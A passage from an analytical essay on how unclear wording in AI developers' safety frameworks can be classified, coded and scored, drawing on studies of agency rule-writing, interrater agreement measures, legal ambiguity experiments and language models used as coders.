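Twelve people also rated a sample of sentences from food-labelling rules, and their ratings separated the high-scoring sentences from the low-scoring ones. Despite its name, the polysemy measure mostly concerns how broad words are, not how many related senses they have.

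After *Auer* was decided in 1997, average legal vagueness and polysemy fell, average laxity rose, and the change in cognitive complexity was not statistically significant. An average can rise merely because it was already rising, so Walters also compared the trends before and after the decision, allowing for differences between departments, subjects and political conditions. Laxity had been increasing before *Auer* and decreased afterwards. None of the other trends changed significantly. He also found no increase after 2005 or 2011, when courts began citing the doctrine more often.

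One result did support the critics. Agencies that had won more of their *Auer* cases used broader terms two years later. Since this was one of two dozen estimates in that part of the study, it may be a coincidence.

Walters attributes the overall result to pressures on agencies to write clearly. Courts can reject a regulation that the agency has not justified with evidence, and a vague rule is hard to justify thoroughly. Officials also cannot be sure who will run the agency later, so they have a reason to fix the meaning now. They tend to value immediate results over freedom they might use years later.

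One weakness of Walters's study, which Bonett raises in *Testing the Effects of Auer Deference*, is Simpson's paradox, in which a combined average moves differently from the averages of the groups that make it up. Walters allowed for differences between departments, but the problem can also arise within a department. Every office could write more vaguely while the department's average vagueness fell, if the offices with the most precise rules were producing a larger share of the department's rules.

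The measures also miss some kinds of latitude, because counting words does not reveal an ambiguous sentence structure or an unforeseen case. The safeguards entry in OpenAI's disputed row contains no words from Walters's list of vague terms. Agencies could also already interpret their own regulations before 1997, so the study tests whether a more prominent doctrine made them write more loosely. It cannot show how they would write if somebody else had always decided what their regulations meant.

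### How far the comparison with agencies goes

Agencies mostly write rules for other people, and loose wording gives them more power over the companies they regulate. A developer probably has a stronger incentive to write loosely, because its framework applies to itself and loose wording directly reduces what it has to do.

Most of the pressures that Walters describes are also weaker for developers. A company does not have to consult the public before it publishes a framework, and no court checks whether it had good evidence for its choice of threshold. SB 53 requires the company to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, but no outside body has to accept it. A company's leadership can change too, though not on a fixed timetable like that of presidential elections.

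But in one respect a developer has less need of loose wording than an agency does, because it can rewrite a clause whenever it wants. Manning's argument depends partly on how slow and costly it is for an agency to amend a regulation. A developer may still prefer to reinterpret the clause, because critics can compare a published revision with the old text, while the company can keep a new reading private. Developers also have reasons to be clear, such as helping staff follow the framework.

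Walters's result therefore offers little reassurance about developers, but it does show that a plausible incentive doesn't prove authors act on it. A critic who accuses a company of leaving a clause loose on purpose needs evidence about that company, such as earlier drafts or a pattern of interpreting clauses in its own favor.

SB 53 may give companies a reason to promise less, or to word their promises more vaguely, because they can owe $1 million for breaking one. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing frameworks from before and after January 2026. But they would have only a dozen or so companies to study, and it would be hard to separate the law's effect from that of rapid progress in AI.

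### Writing the rule of interpretation into the framework

A developer could fill part of the gap in SB 53 by stating in its framework how to settle a disputed clause. Since the law requires it to comply with the framework, it would have to follow this rule too. OpenAI could write:

> If a clause has two reasonable meanings, OpenAI will follow the more protective one until it amends the clause. If a clause lets OpenAI choose between several methods, OpenAI will record why its choice serves the clause's purpose. If a case arises that OpenAI did not foresee when it wrote a clause, the Safety Advisory Group will decide the case in light of the clause's purpose. OpenAI will publish each interpretation before relying on it.

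This rule draws on contract law and purposive interpretation, and leaves borderline cases to a separate rule about doubt. The main difficulty is deciding which meaning is "more protective". Delaying a model that finds software flaws keeps it from attackers, but also from the people who would use it to repair those flaws. The duty to publish an interpretation first could also delay a release over a trivial question, so OpenAI might limit it to disputes about whether a safeguard is necessary.

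OpenAI would still decide what its own rule of interpretation means. It could instead let an outside arbitrator decide serious disputes, but the arbitrator would need access to confidential test results and enough expertise to understand them. OpenAI would also have to give up sole power to choose or dismiss the arbitrator.

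## How well readers agree on what is unclear

A rule for clauses with two reasonable meanings only works if people can recognize those clauses. Experiments suggest that they often can't. Readers disagree about which passages are unclear, and they tend to assume that other people read a text the way they do. Most of these experiments used regulations, contracts or statutes, but the same problems probably affect people who code safety frameworks by assigning each clause to a category.

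### Krippendorff's alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two coders give the same answer. It can mislead, because coders who guess will also agree some of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is how often the coders disagreed, and *D*ₑ is how often they would disagree if all their answers were shuffled at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

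Suppose two coders decide whether each of ten clauses is vague. Both say yes to three clauses, both say no to five, and they split on two, so *D*ₒ is 0.2. Their 20 answers are 8 yes and 12 no. The chance that two answers drawn from these 20 will differ is 2 × 8 × 12 / (20 × 19), or about 0.505. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.505, or about 0.60.

The coders then decide whether the same ten clauses are ambiguous. This time both say no to eight and they split on two. They have again agreed on 80% of the clauses, but alpha is now slightly below zero:

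| Question | Both yes | Both no | Split | Agreement | *D*ₑ | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it vague? | 3 | 5 | 2 | 80% | 0.505 | 0.60 |
| Is it ambiguous? | 0 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 0.189 | −0.06 |
| Both questions pooled | 3 | 13 | 4 | 80% | 0.385 | 0.48 |

The coders never agreed on a single ambiguity, which the pooled figure of 0.48 does not show. Krippendorff recommended relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.80. Neither question would meet even the lower threshold.

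Alpha can be low even when the coders agree on almost every clause. If nearly all the clauses belong to one category, chance alone would produce very high agreement, and a few disagreements can bring alpha down to zero. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) describes the same problem for Fleiss's kappa, a similar measure that several of the studies below use. Researchers should therefore publish the counts as well as alpha.

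### Ambiguities in a health-records regulation

For *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements* (2014), Massey, Rutledge and colleagues gave 17 graduate students 50 minutes to find the ambiguities in 104 lines of an American regulation on electronic health records. The students were taking a course on privacy technology, policy and law. Nine described themselves as technologists, and the other eight were mainly interested in business or legal analysis.

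The students had a list of six types. Four were forms of ambiguity in the narrow sense (lexical, syntactic, semantic and referential). The fifth was vagueness, and the sixth was incompleteness, where a sentence gives too little detail. For example, a requirement to let "certain users" adjust the warnings about drug interactions is incomplete because it does not specify which users. Incompleteness is the closest of the six to generality. The list had no type for open texture.

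On average, each student found 33 ambiguities, about one for every three lines. Vagueness was the most common type, with nearly ten per student. But the students hardly agreed on which of the 23 paragraphs were ambiguous (kappa 0.04). All 17 thought one paragraph was ambiguous and 16 thought another was, but opinions on the other 21 varied widely. The students also failed to agree on whether software engineers could build a system that complied with each paragraph (kappa 0.005).

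The students agreed more on how many ambiguities of each type a paragraph contained, with an intraclass correlation of 0.316, where 1 is again perfect agreement. However, two students could get the same count while pointing to different words.

The two groups also used the labels differently. Technologists found an average of 11.4 cases of incompleteness and 8.6 of vagueness, while the policy group found 6.3 and 11.3. The two groups' totals across both types are fairly close (20.0 and 17.6), so they may have noticed many of the same problems and labelled them differently. Massey and colleagues point out that these types overlap and that software engineers learn to look for incompleteness. If the groups did label the same problems differently, people coding safety frameworks will probably also have trouble telling vagueness from generality, especially if some are lawyers and others are engineers.

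The study was small, used one regulation, and gave students little time for a tiring task. One student found 55 ambiguities in the first eleven paragraphs and none in the rest. Massey and colleagues also decided not to compare the answers with an expert's because, in their view, a statement is ambiguous if a reader finds it so. That makes sense for their broad definition, but it would mean that no coder could be wrong. One student said that a rule about logging users off after a "predetermined time of inactivity" could refer to a time of day. Other people can check whether the words allow that reading, and it seems far-fetched.

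### Vague words in privacy policies

In a privacy policy, as in a safety framework, a company describes its own conduct in its own words. "A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception" (2016), by Jaspreet Bhatia, Travis Breaux, Joel Reidenberg and Thomas Norton, sorts the vague terms in 15 privacy policies into four groups: conditions such as "as necessary", generalisations such as "typically", modal verbs such as "may", and quantifiers such as "some".

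The four researchers had people compare statements in pairs instead of asking them whether a statement was vague. They then ranked the wordings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each wording a score. For two wordings with scores *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that people pick the first as vaguer is *a*/(*a* + *b*). A wording with a score of 3 should therefore be picked as vaguer three times out of four against a wording with a score of 1. In a separate survey, people were less willing to share personal information when the policy was vaguer. "Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation" (2016), by the same four researchers, introduced a way to score whole policies and compared industries under different kinds of regulation.

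Comparing pairs suits vagueness because vagueness comes in degrees, and people making comparisons don't have to decide where it begins. But a ranking doesn't show whether two coders would mark the same phrase in a long document. The groups also cover more than vagueness in the strict sense. "We may share your data" leaves a company free to share or not because of the weak verb "may", even if "share" and "your data" are clear.

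"Disagreeable Privacy Policies" (2015), an earlier study involving Reidenberg and Breaux, tested how people interpreted privacy policies. Experts, graduate students and crowd workers interpreted some statements about collecting data similarly, but they often disagreed about statements on sharing it. The experts also disagreed with one another.

### Overestimating agreement

Readers may not notice that they disagree, because each assumes that most people would read the text as they do. Psychologists call this false consensus bias. In *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (2008), Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson tested for it in 120 people queuing at a concession stand in a park and 64 American judges at a conference.

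Each participant read about one of two insurance disputes. In the first, workers fell ill after inhaling contaminated sand, and the question was whether "pollution" had caused the harm. In the second, a ski lodge used dynamite to level some ground and damaged a neighbour's house, and the question was whether "earth movement" had caused the damage. Participants answered yes, no or "can't decide", then estimated how many people out of 100 would agree with them. The judges' estimates in the table are of agreement among other judges.

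| Readers and term | Answer | Share who gave it | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, "pollution" | Yes | 45% | 61% |
| | No | 42% | 63% |
| Public, "earth movement" | Yes | 40% | 67% |
| | No | 40% | 63% |
| Judges, "pollution" | Yes | 12% | 70% |
| | No | 61% | 69% |
| Judges, "earth movement" | Yes | 23% | 71% |
| | No | 71% | 73% |

Members of the public overestimated how many others agreed with them by about 20 percentage points on average. Judges agreed with one another more often, but those in the minority greatly overestimated how many colleagues shared their view. Only four judges thought the sand was pollution, and on average they expected 70% of their colleagues to agree. People's confidence didn't indicate whether others agreed with them either. Of the 60 members of the public who read about pollution, 54 were at least moderately confident in their answer.

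The estimates all lie between 61% and 73%, while the real shares range from 12% to 71%. People may have guessed that a clear majority would agree with them, which would be a large mistake only where opinion was divided. The judges who thought that the dynamite had not caused earth movement, for example, were about right. The study also used only two terms, which Solan and colleagues chose because courts had disagreed about them.

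Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 138 insurance scenarios and usable answers from 1,338 people. In the scenarios meant to be controversial, people overestimated agreement by about 15 points. When an answer was 10 points more common, their estimate of how common it was rose by only about 2 points.

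The researchers misjudged some cases themselves. For each scenario, they had written one version that they thought the insurance clearly covered and another that they thought it clearly did not. Their expectation matched 89% of answers to the covered versions, but only 72% of answers to the uncovered ones. For a few terms, people answered the supposedly clear versions in much the same way as the controversial one. Someone preparing a test for coders therefore can't rely on their own sense of which clauses are clear, and should try the examples on other people first.

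### Preferred outcomes

Someone who calls a text ambiguous may mean that they are unsure what it means, or that readers would disagree about it even if each were certain. "Ambiguity About Ambiguity" (2010), by Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani, examined this difference in a survey of nearly 1,000 law students (abstract in Blackman, *New Article*, 2009). Students' answers about whether a statute was ambiguous to them depended strongly on which outcome they preferred. This bias did not appear when they judged whether ordinary readers would disagree about the statute.

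*Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (2011), a follow-up by the same three researchers, asked more than 1,500 law students which reading was better. One case concerned an American law that adds prison time for anyone who "uses" a firearm in relation to drug trafficking. The defendant had offered to trade a gun for cocaine. Students first chose the outcome they preferred on policy grounds, then tried to interpret the text without regard to that preference. They mostly failed to set it aside, whether they were looking for the ordinary meaning or the drafters' intent. Preferences had less influence when students predicted how ordinary readers would understand the law.

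Interpretation might also partly shape preference, since a student who finds one reading obviously right may come to like its result. Most participants were in their first semester, so practising lawyers might do better. Still, the same bias could affect disputes over safety frameworks, even when both sides are sincere. A company that lacks a safeguard has a reason to find the relevant clause ambiguous, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, and its critics have a reason to find it clear.

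The remedies suggested by Farnsworth and Solan's results address different problems, although they seem opposite. Asking coders what ordinary readers would think is meant to reduce the influence of the coders' own wishes, but it does not make their predictions about those readers accurate. The remedy for false consensus is to have several people answer separately and count how many agree.

Ben-Shahar, Strahilevitz and colleagues, in *Interpreting a Contract*, propose surveying consumers about a disputed contract term. If no meaning wins a clear majority, the term would count as ambiguous. Such a survey can show that a clause is unclear, but not why, which a drafter needs to know to choose a remedy. Respondents might split evenly over whether a clause covers a case because a word has two meanings, because the case is borderline, or because nobody had thought of such a case before.

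### Language models as coders

Language models can code thousands of clauses cheaply, and some American judges have already consulted them about the meaning of words. But their answers can change with the wording of the question. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the 138 insurance scenarios from the 2023 study and asked about coverage in nine ways. For example, they asked whether the customer was covered, whether the customer was not covered, and whether the model agreed that the customer was covered.

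The nine questions should all lead to the same conclusion. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a scenario produced consistent answers to all of them. One question contained a double negative, which people also find hard, but leaving out the four most troublesome questions raised the share of consistent answers to only 33%. GPT-4 came closest to human opinion. Even with a cut-off chosen to fit the human answers, it predicted the majority view in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

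These results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. GPT-4 dates from 2023, the others had at most 70 billion parameters, and Purushothama and colleagues deliberately chose models with little training beyond the basic stages. They also took each model's first word as its answer, so the models could not reason before answering. The method is still useful because anyone can ask a newer model the same nine questions before relying on it.

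Models can also disagree with each other about a rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Five open models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were not unanimous in over 85%.

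A single dissent is a low bar for disagreement. If each of five models made a random mistake 10% of the time, they would fail to be unanimous in about 41% of cases even if the rule were perfectly clear. He and colleagues therefore also used entropy, a measure that takes account of how evenly the models split:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of models giving each answer. Entropy is 0 if all five agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

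He and colleagues then took the five most disputed rules and told the models how to interpret them, using 12 strategies adapted from legal practice, such as reading the rule narrowly or broadly. Models given no strategy had the highest or nearly the highest entropy for each rule. This supports putting a rule of interpretation into a framework, although the best strategy varied from rule to rule. Agreement is still a limited goal, because five models that all follow an instruction to read narrowly may agree on a reading that the author never intended.

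More capable models disagree too. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses, and the kappa for all three was 0.42. Claude found a problem in 48% of the responses, and the other two each found one in about 36%.

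Most of the disagreements came from different interpretations, not mistakes. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 found nothing false in the resulting curriculum, while Claude judged it inaccurate because it left out two established theories. The two models were applying different rules for what counts as factual. The test scenarios were designed to set one value against another, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary requests.

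People do not clearly do better than models at this task. In *SpecEval* (2025), three human annotators judged 60 responses against statements from the Model Spec. Their kappas (agreement corrected for chance) were low, partly because most of the responses complied. Each annotator agreed with the model judges, on average, at least as well as with the other two annotators.

A model may also fail to mention that a text is unclear. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a model asked whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping". The model answered with an unqualified yes, but said no when prompted differently, and gave a tidy explanation each time. Someone who asked only once would not know that the model could also give the opposite answer.

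### Rules for coding a safety framework

The first rule is to ask coders about other readers instead of their own impression. For a safety framework, these readers should probably be informed outsiders, because much of the public won't know what a checkpoint is. The surveys of law students tested only "ordinary readers", so this change is a guess. The second rule is to make coders write down the evidence for each answer. The instruction could be:

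> Imagine 100 people who know the subject but did not write this framework. Would they disagree about what the clause requires? If so, describe a case they would disagree about, give each answer, and say which words lead to it.

A coder who marks a phrase as ambiguous would write out the competing readings, and one who marks it as vague would describe the borderline case. Other coders can then check whether the words allow both readings or whether the case is really borderline. In the 2023 study, for example, a policy covered "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph", and strong winds drove waves into a house. A coder could write the readings as "damage that the wind does directly" and "damage that the wind sets off". Only the second covers damage from the waves. If the coder wrote only "ambiguous", another coder might not know which readings the first had in mind.

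Coders should also work independently and save their answers before discussing them. Massey and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged whether software requirements met the law, and individuals tended to accept too many requirements while groups tended to reject too many. A discussion can improve the final classification, but agreement after a discussion doesn't show that the instructions were clear. If a language model is one of the coders, the researcher should record its version, repeat the question in different words, and not count two runs of the same model as two independent coders.

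Researchers should report agreement separately for each kind of latitude, along with how common that kind was. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) does this for six kinds of flaw in how AI systems check their own code. Kappa ranges from 0.55 for a flaw that the judges rarely reported to 0.88 for another, so readers would have learned little about either from one overall figure. A clause can contain several kinds of latitude, so coders should answer yes or no for each kind instead of choosing one label.

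None of the experiments described here tested the four categories on a safety framework. Zhu's study coded frameworks for the strength of their commitments and how these changed. The Model Spec studies cover a similar subject, but they measured whether responses complied with the rules, not what made a rule unclear. Agreement was low in the health-records study, which is a reason to expect difficulties, although its students had less time and used a different set of types.

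A direct test would need coders from several professions and enough examples of each kind, since a random sample might contain very few ambiguities. For open texture, it would be better to give all the coders the same unfamiliar case, such as a test model that starts a second model, and ask whether the clause covers it and whether the clause's wording was clear before the case came up. If each coder invented a case instead, nearly all of them would find one that makes a term doubtful, and they would "agree" without having considered the same problem.

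## Scoring commitments without merging the four kinds

Regulators, investors and journalists want to compare developers, so coders often have to score safety frameworks. The comparison only works if equal scores represent roughly equal problems. Current instruments mostly deduct points for unclear wording without recording what makes it unclear.

### What current scores measure

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that experts grade frameworks from A to F on seven criteria. One criterion is transparency, which includes clarity. The language should be easy to understand, precise, concise and consistent, where "precise" means free of ambiguous terms. The concern is that two people can read an imprecise or incomplete commitment and disagree about what the developer has promised. This concern fits ambiguity well, but a general term need not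 cause disagreement, since two readers can agree that "a governance body" allows any of three committees.

Alaga and colleagues suggest that differences between graders could reveal ambiguous passages. Sometimes they will, but if one grader notices only one reading of a clause and another notices only the other, both may give it an A for clarity. Alaga and colleagues also prefer separate grades for the seven criteria to one overall grade, which they think would lose important nuances. The same argument supports grading vagueness, ambiguity, generality and open texture separately within clarity.

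Stelling and colleagues scored twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, such as whether the company explains which risks it leaves out and whether internal auditors check its work. Each criterion gets one of seven marks between 0 and 100%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and Anthropic highest, at 34%, for a version of its policy that it has since replaced. The scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the practice would work.

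A firm promise earns a higher mark than a statement that a company "may consider" something, and some criteria call for leaving as little as possible to discretion. This scoring treats discretion as a single quantity, and it can affect the ranking. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, partly because DeepMind used more discretionary phrases. AI Lab Watch, a broader scorecard of safety practices, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

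Small differences in the totals depend on a few judgements. The criterion for whether a company has described its risk thresholds in words makes up about 2.2% of the total (0.25 × 0.65 × 0.30 × 0.45), so raising its mark from 25% to 50% adds roughly 0.55 percentage points. OpenAI's total was one point below Anthropic's, so two changes of that size would have put OpenAI first. The scale is itself vague, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between the lower mark ("partially addressed") and the higher one ("moderately addressed") is not always sharp.

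One researcher scored most of the criteria and another scored those on governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. Their account includes no measure of agreement such as Krippendorff's alpha.

Zhu measures change between versions instead of the quality of one version. Zhu counts a change to a commitment as material if it alters at least one of six things: the scope, the threshold or trigger, the actor, the strength of the obligation, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. Zhu then codes each commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. If a change strengthens a commitment in one way and weakens it in another, Zhu codes the commitment as "weakened".

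This method can show that a text has become looser, but not which of the four kinds of latitude it has gained. Zhu uses the same code, "weakened", for DeepMind dropping a numerical example, shortening its description of monitoring, changing "will" to "may" and removing the councils' names. The published data also record which of the six things changed, so a reader can separate a change of actor from a change of threshold. But a threshold can become less clear because a vague word has replaced a number or because the new sentence has two readings, and the data would record both as changes to the threshold.

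Ambiguity also makes coding harder, because the coder has to interpret the old text before deciding whether the new text is weaker. Suppose OpenAI rewrote its disputed cybersecurity row to require misalignment safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy. With no "clarified" option among the six outcomes, a coder who had read the old row as unconditional would code the commitment as weakened, while one who had read it as conditional would code it as retained.

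Some wording changes also fall below the threshold for a material change. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced its framework file without changing the version number. In one definition, "i.e." had become "e.g.", which turned a complete list into a list of examples. Zhu does not count this as material, although the old definition clearly excluded items outside the list and it may now be unclear whether the definition covers them.

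Zhu reports high agreement on whether a change was material and on its direction, with alphas above 0.9 when other AI models coded a sample. Agreement was lower on whether developers had announced their changes. Neither Zhu nor Stelling and colleagues tested whether coders agree on why a clause is unclear.

### Two marks of 25% for Amazon

Amazon's framework of February 2025, the only version in Zhu's collection, contains a real example of different kinds of latitude receiving the same score. A model reaches the framework's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if its instruction gives a non-expert "material uplift" beyond what public research and tools provide, and so enables that person to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon.

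Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon 25% for describing its thresholds in words, partly because one of them is "quite broad" and covers four types of weapon. They also gave it 25% for defining the thresholds in numbers, because Amazon does not specify how much uplift is material. The first objection is to generality and the second is to vagueness.

The two problems affect Amazon's duty differently. The trigger is broad, but help with any of the four types is enough to meet it, so Amazon cannot choose which type counts. Separate thresholds for each type would make testing easier to plan but might not reduce Amazon's latitude at all. The word "material", however, lets Amazon decide whether a measured amount of help is enough to require safeguards.

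The equal marks are not a mistake, since the criteria assess different things and Amazon also lost marks for having only one level of threshold per risk. The totals don't distinguish the problems, but the appendix does, because Stelling and colleagues give their reasons and suggest improvements for every score there.

### Ten releases and four clauses

An invented example shows how much equal marks can leave out. A developer makes ten releases in a year. Two are new models and eight are updates to existing models, and all ten can browse the web. The developer's framework has these clauses:

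- **Security:** The safety team will test the security of any release that is a new model and can run code or browse the web.
- **Misuse:** The safety team will test for misuse any release that is substantially more capable than the one before.
- **Governance:** A governance body will review every release.
- **Privacy:** The safety team will check the privacy of any release offered to members of the public.

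A scorer finds something unclear in each clause and gives each of them 1 out of 3 for precision.

The security clause is ambiguous. On one reading, it covers new models that can run code, plus any release that can browse the web, so all ten releases need a test. On the other, it covers only new models that can run code, browse the web, or both, so the two new models need a test but the eight updates don't.

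The misuse clause is vague. Three releases improved by less than 2 points on the developer's main test, which is clearly not substantial, and three improved by more than 30, which clearly is. The other four improved by 10 to 15 points and are borderline cases.

The governance clause is general. The developer has three governance bodies and may choose any of them, but every release needs a review.

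The privacy clause has open texture. It clearly covers the six releases that the developer offered to everyone and excludes the three offered to a single business customer. The developer offered the tenth release only to AI agents that buy services for their users. Nobody had thought of such customers when the developer wrote the clause, and it is unclear whether they are members of the public.

| Clause | Source of the doubt | Mark | Releases where the duty is in doubt | What would help |
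|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Ambiguity | 1 out of 3 | 8 | Choosing a reading |
| Misuse | Vagueness | 1 out of 3 | 4 | A cut-off or a rule about doubt |
| Governance | Generality | 1 out of 3 | 0 | Naming the body |
| Privacy | Open texture | 1 out of 3 | 1 | A ruling on the new case |

The size of the problem depends on the cases as well as on the kind of wording, so these numbers do not show that ambiguity is always the worst. If all ten releases had been new models, both readings of the security clause would have required ten tests, and the ambiguity would have made no difference that year. A vague clause could have ten borderline releases instead of four. A mark for precision measures neither the cases nor the kind of wording.

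### A ranking reversed

A second developer makes the same ten releases. Its framework requires a security test, a misuse test, a privacy check and a governance review for every release. Any employee may carry out the first three by any method, and any governance body may carry out the governance review. The scorer gives the security, misuse and governance clauses 1 out of 3 each. The privacy clause gets 0 because it does not even specify which kinds of data the check should cover.

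| | First framework | Second framework |
|---|---|---|
| Total for precision | 4 out of 12 (33%) | 3 out of 12 (25%) |
| Duties in doubt, out of 40 | 13 | 0 |
| Main choice left open | Who conducts the governance review | Who does all the work, and how |

Each framework has four clauses that could apply to each of ten releases, which makes 40 possible duties. The first framework scores higher for precision but leaves 13 of these duties in doubt, while the second leaves none in doubt. Somebody who wants to know whether the developer has to test a release should therefore prefer the second framework, despite its lower score.

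The framework with the higher total for precision may not be the safer one. Its developer could ask its least experienced employee to do all the testing, and a reader who cares most about the quality of the tests might prefer the other framework. The ranking depends on which question the reader is asking, and the total combines separate questions into one score.

### A record for each clause

A scorer can avoid this by keeping a short record for each clause before giving any marks. It starts with the exact words, the version and date, and the part of the clause that contains the latitude. It then has four entries:

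- **Readings:** each distinct meaning, with a case on which the meanings give opposite verdicts.
- **Borderline zone:** a clear case, a clear non-case and the doubtful cases between them.
- **Choices left open:** what the developer may choose, who chooses, and when.
- **Rule for new cases:** what the developer must do if a case fits none of the categories.

An entry may be empty. Amazon's threshold for weapons could have this record:

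| Entry | Amazon's threshold, February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Part of the clause | Trigger |
| Readings | The public tools used for comparison may include other companies' AI models, or only tools such as search engines. A model that helps novices far more than a search engine, but no more than a public rival, reaches the threshold only on the second reading. |
| Borderline zone | No measurable help is clearly not "material", and help that lets most novices succeed clearly is. Amazon does not specify how to treat results between these. |
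| Choices left open | Few in the trigger, since any of the four types of weapon is enough. Once a model reaches the threshold, Amazon chooses the safeguards. |
| Rule for new cases | None in the clause. A model that made a weapon by controlling laboratory robots might not count as giving "instruction". |

Some repairs are apparent from the record but not from the two marks of 25%. Without adding a number, Amazon could state whether rival models count as public tools, and could add "or carries out the work itself" after the reference to instruction.

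Including the version is important because scores and their explanations can stop matching. Stelling and colleagues lowered DeepMind's score after version 3.0 removed the names of its councils, but their summary of the company still praises it for involving those councils.

The entry for new cases should describe a rule rather than give a number, because nobody can know in advance how many unforeseen cases there will be. The scorer in the invented example could count one unforeseen release only because the year was over. For the other entries, a scorer can estimate the doubtful cases beforehand from a list of likely releases.

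A developer could publish such records itself. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares five frameworks with international risk management standards. It recommends that developers document their risk evaluations and explain how they handle uncertainty or insufficient evidence. The clause record would do something similar for uncertainty about a commitment's wording.

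### When to combine the entries

The total of 13 doubtful duties combines three kinds of latitude, but it is still meaningful because all the counts concern whether a duty applies and cover the same ten releases. The total gives every duty the same weight. If a missed security test is much worse than a missed privacy check, the scorer should publish different weights and explain them.

The total of 13 counts doubtful cases, and one release can have several. Of the ten releases, between eight and ten have at least one doubtful duty, depending on how much the doubtful cases overlap. A scorer who wants the exact number has to check each release, because it can't be worked out from the clause totals.

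The choices a commitment leaves open, such as who conducts a review, do not belong in this total. Naming a reviewer does not clarify whether a review is due, so it cannot make up for an ambiguous trigger. A scorer could mark these choices separately, for example by the share of reviews whose reviewer is known in advance.

The scorer must also divide every framework into clauses in the same way. In Zhu's count, developers did not clearly identify 64% of changes when the unit is a single commitment, but 49% when it is a whole section. Wording scores could shift similarly if one coder treated a sentence as one clause and another split it into three.

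Combining the entries into one total is little help to a drafter repairing a clause, who needs to know what is wrong with it. It can also hide changes over time, since a developer that removes an ambiguity but makes a threshold vaguer could end up with the same total.

### Objections to separate scoring

The source of the doubt may seem unimportant, because a developer that wants to avoid its duties can exploit any unclear wording. In the invented example, the developer could avoid eight security tests by taking the narrow reading of the security clause, four misuse tests by deciding that none of the four borderline improvements was substantial, and one privacy check by denying that AI agents are members of the public. It could not avoid any of the ten governance reviews, but it could send them all to the most lenient committee.

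The kind of latitude still affects what a determined developer can get away with and how easily. The developer can remove eight tests with one decision about what the security clause means, but it has to decide each of the four borderline releases separately, and critics can compare those decisions with one another and with earlier ones. The objection is stronger when a developer is willing to break or rewrite its framework, because then even a clear clause offers little protection.

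Another objection is that outsiders face the same uncertainty whatever its source. A hospital that wants to buy a model may only need to know whether anyone has tested it for misuse, and "perhaps not" is equally unwelcome whether it comes from an ambiguity or a borderline case. The hospital can reasonably use the combined count for that purpose.

But what the hospital should do next depends on the source of the doubt. If the clause is ambiguous, the hospital can ask the developer which reading it follows, and one answer settles it for every release. If the clause is vague, the developer can explain how it classified this release, but the next one may be just as doubtful. If the clause is general, the hospital can ask who did the test and judge their competence. If the release is of a kind nobody foresaw, there may be no answer yet, and the hospital could make the test a condition of the purchase.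 An investor or a regulator would also learn more from these questions than from asking the developer to be "more precise".

The most serious objection is that finer categories make coding less reliable, and Zhu's results give it some support. When a developer had published an account of its revision, coders classified each change as announced in that account, partly announced, or "silent" (left out). Two AI models that had not done the original coding then coded a sample, and the table shows how well their codes agreed with Zhu's.

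| Decision | Alpha, Claude Opus 5.5 | Alpha, Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the change material? | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Announced, partly announced or silent? | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Announced, or one of the other two? | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Silent, or one of the other two? | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Merging two of the three categories helped less than one might expect. In the last row, simple agreement rose from 76% to 94%, but chance agreement accounts for much of that rise. Merging the other pair slightly lowered one model's alpha. These figures come from only 33 changes, so small differences between them mean little.

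A later step in Zhu's study is stronger evidence for the objection. After a review of disputed codes, the share of changes coded as silent fell from 53% to 30%, while the combined share of silent and partly announced changes fell only from 67% to 64%. The narrower category therefore depended heavily on where the coders drew the line. People who code latitude could have the same trouble with vagueness and generality, which the students in the health-records experiment seem to have labelled differently.

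Zhu responded by publishing both figures, and scorers of frameworks can do the same. For each release on a list, coders would first decide whether a duty is in doubt and then record why. If they agree on whether the duty is in doubt but not on why, the scorer can still publish the first result and treat the labels for the reasons as provisional.

A single mark can also make coders seem to agree more than they do. Suppose two coders give the misuse clause 1 out of 3. One thinks "substantially" is vague, and the other thinks "the one before" could mean the previous release of any model or the previous version of the same model. Their marks match, but the first coder would fix the clause by adding a cut-off and the second by specifying which release to compare with. Separate entries would show that the coders had noticed different problems, and in this case both would be right.

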